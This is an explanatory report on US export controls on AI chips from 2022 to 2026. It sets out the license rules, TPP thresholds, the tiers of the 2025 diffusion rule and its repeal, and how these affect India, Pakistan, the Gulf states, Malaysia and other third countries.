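# How US AI chip export controls aimed at China affect India, the Gulf states and other third countries

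## What are AI chip export controls, and how did they first reach states other than China?

US export controls aimed at China can also restrict buyers in countries such as India and the United Arab Emirates. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted sales to China of AI chips, which are processors, such as Nvidia's H100, powerful enough to train or run advanced AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. It has repeatedly extended them to third states, meaning countries other than the United States and China, mostly on the ground that chips sold there might end up with Chinese users. An effect on a country that was not the target of the controls is called a spillover.

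Chips supply compute, the computing power used to develop AI. Governments have come to treat compute as a strategic good, which invites a comparison with arms. In a strategic chain, one state arms against a second, and the second arms in response, which alarms a third. The usual example is the nuclear chain from the United States to China, India and Pakistan. Whether chip controls have effects along the same chain depends first on the legal details of whom they bind.

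### Why governments can control chips

Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but chips are physical, expensive and hard to make. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that compute appeals to regulators because outsiders can detect the power-hungry facilities that large training runs need, sellers can withhold chips from particular buyers, and officials can measure how much computing a chip does.

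Withholding AI chips works because so few companies supply them. Nvidia designs most of them, AMD is a distant second, and Google designs its own. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the leading chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Almost every step relies on American design software or factory equipment, which gives the US government legal power over factories abroad.

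The US has less control over a chip once it has left the seller. As Ansari points out, the controls depend on someone being able to check who is using a chip after the sale, notice diversion (when a permitted buyer passes controlled chips to a forbidden one) and stop a forbidden buyer from renting the same compute over a network. The controls themselves don't provide any of these abilities. Much of what BIS did after 2022 can be understood as a substitute for them. BIS had no good way to track the chips, so it required licenses for exports to places from which they might be diverted.

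### How a US license reaches a chip made in Taiwan

A license requirement means that an item may not go to a given destination or user without BIS's permission. BIS also announces how it will treat applications, which matters as much as the requirement itself. It generally grants the license under a presumption of approval and refuses it under a presumption of denial.

The license requirement applies to a chip's first export, to any later shipment from one foreign country to another, and to transfers between users inside a country. An Indian company that bought H100s without needing a license would still need one to send them on to China.

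Many AI chips never pass through the United States, and for these BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies US export law to a foreign-made item if the item is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose major equipment is such a product. The item must also be going to a covered destination, and BIS has repeatedly changed which destinations count. For AI chips, the rule covered China in October 2022 and a much longer list of countries a year later. In January 2025, according to the law firm Covington, BIS extended it to every destination.

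TSMC makes the H100 in Taiwan with American software and machines, so the chip meets the production test wherever it ships from. Under the published rules of October 2022, a distributor could sell one to a data center in Abu Dhabi without a license, because Abu Dhabi is not in China. From late 2023, the same sale required a license.

BIS classifies destinations using its Country Groups, which sort states by type of concern and are much older than the AI chip controls. Group D lists the states that concern BIS in five columns: D:1 for national security, D:2 for nuclear weapons, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Group A lists members of the international export control regimes, and its columns A:5 and A:6 mark countries that BIS trusts enough to give easier terms. A country can appear in both groups,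 as Israel does.

### Measuring a chip: TPP and the H100

BIS also needs a line between an AI chip and an ordinary processor. It draws the line with total processing performance (TPP), a single figure for a chip's arithmetic power:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as it does on manufacturers' data sheets. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying speed by bit length puts the different modes on one scale. A chip's TPP is the highest result. TPP ignores the doubled speed that manufacturers often advertise for calculations that skip zeros.

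The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. Its TPP is the same on 8-bit numbers, because the speed doubles while the length halves. Dividing any quantity of TPP by 15,800 converts it to H100-equivalents. Nvidia's older A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so a thousand A100s come to about 316 H100-equivalents. TPP measures only arithmetic, and leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, which both matter a good deal when thousands of chips train one model.

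The TPP measure dates from October 2023. The original 2022 rule used a similar product of speed and bit length, but companies complained that there were several ways to calculate it. That rule also covered only chips with very fast links to other chips, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, with slower links but much the same computing speed. BIS then dropped the link test and set the main threshold at a TPP of 4,800, just under the A100's. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls into the top class if its performance density, roughly TPP per square millimeter of chip, is 5.92 or more. The density test is meant to stop buyers from matching the power of a few forbidden chips by combining a larger number of small ones.

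### From China to the Gulf, 2022 to 2023

The first restrictions came in August 2022, when US officials told Nvidia and AMD by letter that they would need licenses to sell their most powerful chips to China and Russia. According to Nvidia's account, which the business news site AGBI later quoted, the officials were concerned about military use in China and diversion to Chinese military users.

On October 7, 2022, BIS issued a public rule that required a license for AI chips bound for China and for computers containing them, and restricted help to Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip factories. BIS argued that AI models trained on such chips could improve the design of conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction, and could serve high-tech surveillance. The AI governance researcher Haydn Belfield, whom Ansari quotes, described this rule and its successor as "the beginnings of a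 de facto non-proliferation regime" for the best AI chips. The 2022 rule left an obvious gap in that regime, because a company in Dubai could buy as many H100s as Nvidia would sell it, and so could the Dubai subsidiary of a Chinese company, unless BIS had blacklisted that company by name.

BIS began to close the gap in mid-2023, again by letter. It can impose a license requirement on a single company by notifying that company privately, without announcing it to the public. This requirement became public when Nvidia disclosed it in its quarterly report of August 28, 2023. It applied to some A100 and H100 products going to certain customers and regions, "including some countries in the Middle East." Nvidia gave no reason for the requirement and did not name the countries. Fox News reported that a person familiar with the matter had confirmed that AMD was affected too.

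Washington would not name the countries either. John Calabrese, who teaches US foreign policy at the American University in Washington, told the German broadcaster DW that the most likely were Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Iran was already under a comprehensive US embargo, so a new restriction would have mattered mainly for the two Gulf monarchies. A Commerce Department spokesperson said that the administration "has not blocked chip sales to the Middle East," in a statement carried by Fox News. This was accurate in a narrow sense, because having to apply for a license is different from being refused one. Still, buyers in the region had to learn about the restriction from an American company's report to its shareholders and guess whether it applied to them.

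The trade at stake was small at that point. According to AGBI, countries other than the United States, China and Taiwan made up 13.9 percent of Nvidia's $13.5 billion in sales that quarter, or about $1.9 billion. The Middle East's share of that amount is unknown.

### The October 2023 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), made public on October 17, 2023, extended the license requirement from China and Macau to every destination in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to the same destinations, so making a chip in Taiwan did not avoid the requirement. The rule was due to take effect on November 17, but TrendForce's *Nvidia says US speeded up new export restrictions on AI chips* (2023) reported that the government moved the date forward for Nvidia within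 a week of the announcement.

BIS said it wanted to hinder the diversion of chips through third countries, especially those with commercial and research ties to China in AI. It cited public reporting that Chinese companies were using foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips, and were accessing and operating data centers outside China that contained them. These reasons all concern China, not what countries such as Saudi Arabia or Vietnam might do with AI for their own purposes.

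Under a separate provision that took effect in November 2023, a company needed a license to receive AI chips anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. This applied even in countries that BIS did not otherwise restrict. For example, a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Delhi needed a license for an H100, while an Indian firm in the same city did not. BIS aimed the rule at Chinese cloud companies that might set up servers abroad and train their models there.

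The provision did not cover remote access, the use of chips over a network. A Chinese company that rented time in a Malaysian-owned data center received no chip, so no export to it took place. BIS knew about the problem and asked cloud providers to comment on possible rules, including a duty to verify their customers' identities.

The terms for the newly covered states depended heavily on which column of Country Group D they were in. BIS promised a presumption of approval for destinations in D:1 and D:4, provided the buyer had no parent in Macau or a D:5 country. It applied a presumption of denial to D:5, which lists more than twenty countries, including China, Russia, Iran, Cambodia, Haiti and Zimbabwe. On paper, the harshest spillover therefore fell on poor states that had almost no AI industry and attracted almost no attention, while the Gulf states, which had the money to buy chips in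 quantity, got milder treatment. BIS also created an exception for weaker chips and for powerful consumer chips. Sellers could ship these to D:1 and D:4 destinations without a license or notification, but for China they had to notify BIS beforehand and wait up to 25 days.

Even with a presumption of approval, the buyer has to wait, the seller has to prepare an application, and neither can be sure of the answer. In its securities filing on the day of the announcement, Nvidia (2023) warned investors that it could not be sure of receiving licenses, or of receiving them in time, and that it might have to move some operations out of the affected countries. BIS tried to limit the effect on supply chains with a temporary general license, valid to the end of 2025. It let companies without a parent in an affected country keep assembling, testing and distributing AI chips there, as long as the finished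 goods went elsewhere.

Sellers' caution can add to the burden of the controls. One company commenting on the 2022 rule told BIS that firms without specialist lawyers would "over-comply" and turn down lawful business. BIS denied that its rules were so hard to understand, but it simplified the chip definitions and added a list of warning signs. For a chip factory, one such sign is an order for a processor with more than 50 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion) and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips use.

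Nvidia had little to lose in the short run. Fortune (2023) reported that November that China and the other affected destinations had brought in about a quarter of its data center revenue. The company expected those sales to drop sharply, but it expected growth elsewhere to more than make up for the loss. When other buyers are waiting for every H100, most of the burden of a wider control falls on the buyers who have to apply and wait, which in 2023 meant those in Riyadh and Abu Dhabi.

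### Which states the rule covered

The October 2023 rule refers to groups of countries, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. The table below applies the rule to a local company with no Chinese parent that wanted to buy H100s. It uses the November 2024 edition of the list, from shortly before the next major change to the controls.

| State | Country Groups that decide the matter | Did the buyer need a license? | How BIS would review it |
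|---|---|---|---|
| China | D:1, D:4, D:5 | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| India | A:5; not in Group D | No | – |
| Pakistan | D:4 (also D:2, D:3) | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| UAE | D:4 (also D:3) | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| Saudi Arabia | D:4 (also D:3) | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| Malaysia | Not in Group D | No | – |
| Singapore | A:6; not in Group D | No | – |
| Vietnam | D:1 (also D:3) | Yes | Presumption of approval |
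| Israel | D:4, but also A:6 | No | – |

India was exempt from the 2023 rule because it was not in Group D, and its place in A:5 would have exempted it even if it had been. Neither classification had anything to do with AI. India used to be in D:2, D:3 and D:4, the nuclear, chemical and missile columns. The Bureau of Industry and Security removed it from all three in January 2011, to carry out a November 2010 understanding between the two governments about bringing India into the international export control regimes. In 2018 the US moved India up to A:5, which the Export Compliance Training Institute describes as opening a large number of items to Indian buyers without a license. If India had stayed in D:4 and out of A:5, the 2023 rule would have covered it.

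It did cover Pakistan that way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2011) lists Pakistan in D:2, D:3 and D:4, and the 2024 edition still lists it under three Group D entries. For AI chips, Pakistan formally faced the same terms as the UAE, a license requirement with a presumption of approval. In practice, BIS's separate restrictions on named companies and on nuclear and missile uses weigh much more heavily on Pakistani buyers. Of the two states at the far end of the supposed strategic chain, Pakistan needed a license and India did not, because of lists that BIS had drawn up with older weapons in mind.

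The UAE and Saudi Arabia were each in D:3 and D:4 by 2011. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS records that the UAE remained in those two columns until July 10, 2026. Nvidia's filing at the time of the rule also described it as covering Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Vietnam and excluding Israel. The other Gulf monarchies, Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar, were in D:4 as well. D:1 added Mongolia and several former Soviet republics, from Moldova to Uzbekistan.

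Malaysia and Singapore were free to buy the chips. If the aim was to stop diversion, this was the oddest gap in the controls, since both are major hubs of the electronics trade and have close commercial ties to China. A list of countries with missile programs of concern is only a rough guide to where smugglers would route servers. BIS probably used such lists because it already had them and exporters knew how to use them. That choice made pressure to widen the controls again likely from the outset.

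### The 2024 program for foreign data centers

BIS amended the chip controls again in 2024, and one of the changes made buying chips easier. Under the 2023 rules, a company building a large data center in a covered state needed a license for each shipment of chips. In September 2024 BIS announced that it was opening its validated end user program to data centers, effective October 2. A validated end user is a company that BIS has approved in advance to receive controlled goods without a separate license for each shipment. The program was older, and in 2023 its list of approved companies still included a Chinese subsidiary of AMD.

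According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State would all vet an operator's application. The operator would have to commit to extensive physical and computer security, report to BIS on its operations, and agree to on-site reviews. In return, BIS would list the data center by name and location in the regulations, and US exporters could ship to it under a general authorization.

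BIS could also ask for assurances from the government of the country where the data center stood. Microsoft's investment in the Abu Dhabi company G42 had already involved such assurances earlier that year. An Emirati ministry might now have to make promises to Washington about keeping Nvidia's chips from China before a private company on its territory could buy them. About three months after the program began, BIS expanded it into the much broader diffusion rule of January 2025, which sorted every country into three tiers and put limits on India for the first time.

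## What did the January 2025 diffusion rule let each country buy?

Until January 2025, a company in India or Malaysia could buy as many AI chips as Nvidia would sell it. On January 13, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. The rule required a license to send AI chips to any country, with exceptions and quantity limits that depended on where the buyer was based. Companies had until May 15 to comply, but they never had to, because BIS announced that month that it would rescind the rule. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS also told its enforcement officials not to apply it. The limits still matter because they show, in figures, how much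 compute Washington was prepared to see in other countries.

### The three tiers

The top tier consisted of 18 US allies and partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company based in one of these places could buy any number of AI chips for use in any of them. It had to certify that it would not pass the chips to companies outside the tier, or rent them to such companies to train the most advanced models.

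The lowest tier consisted of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS kept its existing presumption of denial for them.

Every other country was in the middle tier. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, puts the number of countries under limits at about 120. The tier included India, Pakistan, the Gulf monarchies, Israel, Singapore, Malaysia, Brazil, Switzerland and Poland.

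A buyer's tier depended on where its ultimate parent was based as well as on its own location. An Indian company's data center in Frankfurt would not have qualified for Germany's exemption. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, uses Volvo as an example. The carmaker is Swedish, but the Chinese company Geely owns most of it, so BIS would have treated it as Chinese.

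### From TPP to a number of chips

BIS wrote all its limits in TPP. The limit for each middle-tier country was 790,000,000 TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. To turn that into chips, one divides it by the TPP of a single H100, which Patel and colleagues put at exactly 15,831:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,831 ≈ 49,901 H100s

This is the source of the "50,000 chips" figure that press reports and governments usually quoted. It applied to each country in the tier, so India had the same limit as Iceland.

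The country limit of 50,000 H100-equivalents was about six times the computing power of the cluster that trained GPT-4. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on roughly 25,000 A100s. In TPP, that is about 7,900 H100-equivalents. Because the limit was fixed in TPP, countries could have bought fewer chips as chips became more powerful. By Harithas's conversion, 50,000 H100s equal about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,000 of its GB300s, which the company was due to start selling in 2025.

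The limit that Harithas describes as shrinking would have shrunk only in the number of chips. Thirteen thousand GB300s do as much arithmetic as 50,000 H100s, so the country would not have lost any compute. But it would have fallen behind everyone without a limit, because the performance of AI hardware was doubling about every 1.9 years.

### Four ways to get chips in the middle tier

Small orders were the easiest, because a buyer could import up to 26,900,000 TPP in a calendar year, or 1,699 H100s, without a license. BIS excluded sales through distributors from this allowance, and the buyer had to certify that it had not already used up the year's amount. The seller passed the certificate to BIS and gave advance notice of shipments of about 200 H100s or more. BIS counted orders by ultimate parent, so a group could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. As Patel and colleagues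 point out, this part of the rule loosened the controls for many Middle Eastern and Central Asian buyers, who had needed a license for even a single chip since 2023.

A larger order needed a license and, unless the buyer had validated status, counted toward the country limit. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed for that country reached 790 million TPP, and after that it would refuse. Applicants had to attach a purchase order for the actual quantity, and the license generally expired after a year, so it was hard to reserve a share of the limit for later. A single cloud company would have used up a country's whole limit by building a cluster of 13,000 GB300s, which Patel and colleagues estimated would cost around $1 billion.

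Governments could get up to double the limit, or about 99,800 H100s, by assuring Washington that they would protect the chips. BIS created a list in the regulations for countries that had done so, but it was empty on the day of publication.

Companies with bigger plans could apply to become national validated end users, one of two categories into which BIS split its 2024 program for foreign data centers. Companies from anywhere outside D:5 and Macau could apply. Each approved company got its own limit in each country where it held an authorization. The limit started at 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 and rose each quarter, to about 100,000 H100s at the end of that year, 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. These chips did not count toward the country limit, and BIS set no maximum number of approved companies. A country with three approved companies could have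 hosted about 960,000 H100s in 2027, nearly twenty times the country limit. In practice, the country limit therefore constrained countries whose companies could not or would not get US approval.

The other half of the program was for companies based in the United States or the top tier, and in practice above all for the big American cloud companies. A universal validated end user needed only one authorization to build data centers anywhere outside D:5 and Macau. BIS attached three ceilings:

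- at most 25 percent of the company's AI compute could be outside the United States and the top tier;
- at most 7 percent could be in any one middle-tier country;
- an American company had to keep at least half of its compute in the United States.

For a cloud company with a million H100-equivalents, 7 percent is 70,000. That is more than the whole country limit, and these chips did not count toward it. Customers in the middle tier could rent them.

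BIS also restricted what the chips could be used for. It introduced a license requirement for unpublished model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with a copy can use to run it. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless they were less capable than the best model with published weights. By default, BIS would deny licenses for buyers based outside the top tier. Validated end users also needed BIS's permission to train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold in a middle-tier country or for a customer based in one.

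That condition mattered because the chip limits alone would not have kept middle-tier companies below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Running at 40 percent of their 16-bit speed, a fairly typical rate for a large training run, 60,000 H100s would reach it in about seven weeks.

### A company that wants 60,000 H100s

Suppose an Indian data center company had wanted 60,000 H100-equivalents by 2027, or about 950 million TPP. It could have bought 1,699 chips a year through small orders, or about 5,100 over three years. The country limit would have allowed it about 50,000 more if no one else in India ordered any. Using both, the company would still have been about 5,000 chips short.

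| Route | H100-equivalents available by 2027 | Enough? | What it required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | About 5,100 | No | A certificate and notice to BIS |
| Licenses under the country limit | 49,901 for all of India | No | A license and a firm purchase order |
| Licenses under a doubled limit | About 99,800 for all of India | Yes, if other buyers left enough | The same, plus an agreement between the two governments |
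| National validated end user | About 320,000 for the company | Yes, from the third quarter of 2025 | Approval by four US departments, security measures and a break with Chinese suppliers |
| Renting from a US cloud company | Up to 7 percent of the provider's compute | Yes, if the provider had about 860,000 | Little from the customer, but no training above the 10²⁶ line |

A doubled limit would have worked in theory, but New Delhi would have had to negotiate it, and the company would have taken 60 percent of the country's supply. Renting was simpler, but the company would have owned none of the chips. Because it sells data center capacity, renting from Microsoft or Google would also have made it a customer of its largest competitors.

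That left national validated status. The quarterly limit works out at 59,976 H100s for the second quarter of 2025, 24 short of the target, and about 80,000 for the third, so the obstacle would have been the conditions rather than the quantity. The Bureau of Industry and Security required data centers to meet FedRAMP High, the standard for the US government's most sensitive unclassified cloud data, and an accredited assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could have no windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless there was an alarm system with a response time of 15 minutes. The company had to vet everyone with unescorted access, and keep out anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another D:5 state.

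Twice a year, the company would have reported its chips and its current customers to BIS. It also had to explain how it could verify that the chips were still in India, for example by measuring the travel time of signals between the chips and nearby secure servers.

Besides promising not to resell chips in China, the company had to show that it no longer depended on AI chips or advanced networking equipment from companies based in D:5 countries or Macau, or on equipment that the US Federal Communications Commission lists as a security risk, which includes Huawei's. It could have no ties, including joint research, to military or military-intelligence users as US export law defines them. It had to follow the American restrictions on investing in Chinese technology as if it were an American company, and disclose its joint ventures with Chinese firms and any Chinese shareholders and lenders.

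Harithas expected this to be expensive, since many middle-tier countries had built Chinese networking equipment into their infrastructure because it was cheap. BIS was using the chips as leverage over what else went into a foreign company's data center, although export control officials do not usually take much interest in supplier lists.

It is unclear whether the company also needed its government's help. In one passage, BIS wrote that assurances between the governments "may be sought" before it granted national status. In another, it made an arrangement between the governments a condition of eligibility and added that the status could end if either government withdrew. Harithas reads the requirement as strong encouragement. If the arrangement was mandatory, a company whose government was on poor terms with Washington could have been refused for lack of one.

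### Why limit the number of chips abroad?

Before 2025, BIS had tried to keep even small numbers of AI chips out of particular countries. The diffusion rule extended controls to large numbers of chips going anywhere else. BIS argued that every export, even to an ally with good controls, adds some risk of theft or diversion, and it again cited Chinese companies that had bought chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. If every country required a license, BIS would at least know where the chips were.

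Limiting the quantity was meant to make up for weak enforcement. Harithas explains that the US would reduce the worldwide surplus of chips that could eventually reach China, rather than try to police every buyer. Bulk exports would go to companies that BIS had vetted and could inspect. There was reason to worry about the surplus. According to Patel and colleagues, Malaysia alone had about 3 gigawatts of data center capacity under construction, as much as Meta used worldwide at the start of 2024. They also report that Chinese firms such as ByteDance could already use AI chips abroad without restriction through cloud companies.

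The drafters also wanted the largest clusters to be in the United States and the top tier. BIS set the quarterly limits for national validated end users about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster it thought developers would need to train the most advanced model. It argued that the delay would give governments time to understand each generation of models and prepare safeguards before others could build the next one. BIS offered American developers universal status instead of keeping all the chips at home because, it argued, they would need clusters abroad to keep their lead. Lennart Heim's *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a paper for the research organization RAND, describes compute as the leverage in this strategy that the US could use to shape how AI spread to the rest of the world.

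Adding up the limits weakens the argument about surplus. About 120 countries could each have bought 49,901 H100s, or roughly six million in total, before counting small orders, validated companies or American clouds. Most of those countries were never going to order close to 50,000, so their limits would not have affected the world's stock of chips. The limits would have constrained perhaps a dozen places with large building plans, and for those, vetting big buyers was probably the more effective part of the rule.

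### The dispute over the design

BIS issued the rule first and asked for comments afterward. By mid-May, the Federal Register docket listed 67.

Nvidia attacked the rule on the day it appeared, arguing that it would make American companies less competitive without making the country safer. Nvidia had an obvious commercial interest, and Patel and colleagues agreed that the limits would hamper its sales of newer chips. BIS replied that trade would continue largely unimpeded because it had aimed the rule at the frontier of AI development. BIS may have been right about total volume. Patel and colleagues thought that worldwide shipments might not fall much, since companies would move their planned clusters to the United States and top-tier countries or hand them to the big American cloud companies.

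This doesn't help a data center developer in Malaysia or Brazil, and much of the criticism was about who would bear the burden. Patel and colleagues counted 19 requirements for validated status and called the result regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Those companies already had the security staff and compliance systems, as Harithas also notes, while a middle-tier applicant would have had to build them. BIS could reply that the same conditions applied to nearly everyone, and that large, experienced operators are easier to supervise. Microsoft's actions don't fit the theory very well. In February 2025 it asked the new Trump administration to drop the quantity limits on the middle tier, though it was among the companies best placed to gain from them. A cloud company with customers in 100 countries has reasons to dislike a 7 percent ceiling, even if its smaller rivals are worse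 off.

Critics also doubted that BIS could enforce the rule, and the exception for small orders was the obvious weak point. Six unrelated shell companies ordering 1,699 H100s each could collect more than 10,000 in a year without a license. Patel and colleagues point out that Huawei had used a complicated network of shell companies to buy other restricted chips and equipment, and they expected such schemes to get past the US government again. In the exception's defense, most chip orders are small and harmless, and BIS would have had a certificate and a named owner for each, which it had previously lacked in places such as Malaysia. Those records would have been more useful for investigating shipments afterward than for stopping them. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #H100*, a page of trade news, reported after the repeal that officials were considering a threshold of about 500 instead.

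Many governments objected more to their ranking than to the limits. In *The US AI Diffusion Framework*, an article for The Diplomat, Fatih Oktay objected that the rule would divide countries into AI "haves" and "have nots" according to their willingness to side with Washington against China. The rule ranked Poland and the Baltic states, all NATO members, below Ireland, which is not in NATO, and several European governments protested.

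Defenders argued that the rule took little away from middle-tier countries, because more than three quarters of the world's AI data center capacity was already in the United States and the top tier, and few middle-tier countries were serious contenders to build the most advanced models. Harithas objects that telling a country "you are not allowed to try" is different from telling it that it was never going to win. He adds that some countries did lose out, above all Malaysia, which was on course to become the world's third-largest data center country by 2026. He also warns that middle-tier states might turn away from American technology, toward China or a more modest system of their own.

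Harithas concedes that resentment might be worth accepting if AI as capable as humans were only two or three years away. People who expected that, and who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage, could accept a good deal of resentment from countries such as Poland and India, while people who expected slower progress thought the United States was losing goodwill it would need for decades. Much of the disagreement over the rule came from these different expectations, which the export data could not have settled.

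### How BIS sorted the countries

BIS said a top-tier country needed government measures against the diversion of advanced technology and an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further the security interests the country shared with the United States. It did not publish an assessment of any country or explain how it weighed the two criteria. The only improvement it offered was the doubled limit, and it did not say what a government would have to do to move up a tier.

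Outsiders had to guess how BIS chose the top tier. Harithas suggests that it began with close allies and major chip producers, then removed those whose export controls it did not trust. He thinks the Gulf states were left out because they are outside Western intelligence sharing, India because of its history of nonalignment, and Switzerland because of its neutrality. Southeast Asian and Eastern European countries, in his view, were diversion risks. These explanations are plausible, but neutrality can't have been decisive by itself, because Ireland is also militarily neutral and was in the top tier. Patel and colleagues infer from Singapore's placement in the same tier as Yemen that Washington believed smugglers were moving a lot of chips through Singapore, but this reads too much into the placement. The middle tier was every country on neither of the other two lists, so a country could end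 up there without BIS having reached any conclusion about it.

The diffusion rule departed from the old weapons lists in one respect, by putting India and Pakistan in the same middle tier. Both had the same limit of 49,901 H100s and the same small-order allowance. In 2023 India had been exempt, while Pakistan had needed a license because it was in D:4. Under the new rule, India no longer benefited from being in A:5, the column for trusted partners. Pakistani companies that BIS had not blacklisted could have bought small quantities without a license for the first time since 2023.

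## Which US rules have applied to third states since May 2025?

The diffusion rule put India and Pakistan in the same tier, but the tiers never applied in practice. On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and the older country lists still determined who needed a license. For the next year and a half, an Indian or Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could buy any number of AI chips without a license, while a Pakistani or Saudi company had to apply for one. In November 2026, BIS imposed a license requirement on Malaysia, Singapore and three other states, and began to control the rental of compute to Chinese companies anywhere in the world.

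### The withdrawal of May 2025

In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status," repeating some of what foreign governments had been saying. BIS also promised one regulation to repeal the rule formally and another to replace it, but gave no date for either.

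BIS announced the repeal in a press release, which cannot change a regulation. *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*, a note by the law firm Baker McKenzie, pointed out that BIS had not published a repeal in the Federal Register, so the text of the regulations was unchanged. It still contained a license requirement for AI chips going to every country. Companies shipping to India without a license were relying on BIS's instruction to its staff not to enforce the rule, an instruction it could have reversed in a day.

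The controls from before 2025 remained in force. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* lists China, Russia and certain Middle Eastern countries as still subject to them. A Saudi company therefore needed a license in June 2025, as it had in June 2024.

On the day of the withdrawal, BIS also issued guidance on Huawei's AI chips, on diversion and on the training of Chinese AI models. The training guidance dealt with rented compute. A company might need a license to supply chips to a foreign data center if it knew that they would train models for a customer from China or another D:5 country, and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. US export law counts awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, so a seller could not protect itself by declining to ask. But a Malaysian data center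 could still rent its chips to a Chinese company to train an ordinary commercial model.

The guidance on diversion listed warning signs for sellers, including an order from a customer that had never received such chips before October 2022. Nearly every new data center company in Johor or Hyderabad fits that description. Morrison Foerster explain that a seller who sees a warning sign may still make the sale but has to look into it, for example by visiting the data center or tracing the buyer's owners. BIS may treat a failure to do so as an aggravating factor if the chips are diverted. Buyers in third states were therefore not subject to the quantity limits but faced more questions from their suppliers.

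### Could Chinese subsidiaries abroad buy chips?

The way BIS withdrew the diffusion rule also gave exporters reason to doubt that an older control still applied, although BIS had meant to keep it. This was the November 2023 license requirement for companies abroad with a parent in China or another D:5 country. In January 2025, BIS moved this requirement for the most powerful chips to a different section of the regulations and made it part of the diffusion rule's new worldwide requirement. Four months later, it stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement.

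Billions of dollars in chips could depend on whether the requirement had lapsed. If it had, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could have ordered Nvidia's latest chips as freely as a Malaysian company could. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the dispute was over whether Chinese AI companies had done this, and that the chips included Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100's. The law firm Crowell & Moring traced the confusion to the May 2025 announcement.

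The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took more than a year to settle whether Chinese-headquartered buyers still needed a license. In *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), a one-page document dated May 31, BIS explained that this requirement predated the diffusion rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule had never covered those buyers. BIS had promised non-enforcement only for chips going to buyers without a parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* gives Singapore, the UAE and Malaysia as examples of places where a Chinese-owned buyer needs a license.

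In the guidance, BIS told genuine data center operators that, "until further notice," they need not stop using or servicing chips they already had. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement*, this extends to data centers that may have received chips without a valid license. BIS probably had little choice, since it could not reasonably expect foreign operators to shut down working data centers over a provision that American exporters had found unclear. It did remind companies how to report their own violations.

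The guidance did not change the legal requirements for a Malaysian company with no Chinese owners. In practice, such a company had to provide more proof of its ownership, because sellers could no longer rely on the delivery address. Crowell & Moring advised exporters to trace the ultimate owners of all their customers, regardless of location.

### Offers instead of limits

With the limits gone, Washington could no longer offer to double a country's limit in return for promises to protect the chips it imported. The Trump administration turned to promoting American AI abroad. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* traces the program to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. In an executive order that month, President Trump told the Commerce Department to set up the program.

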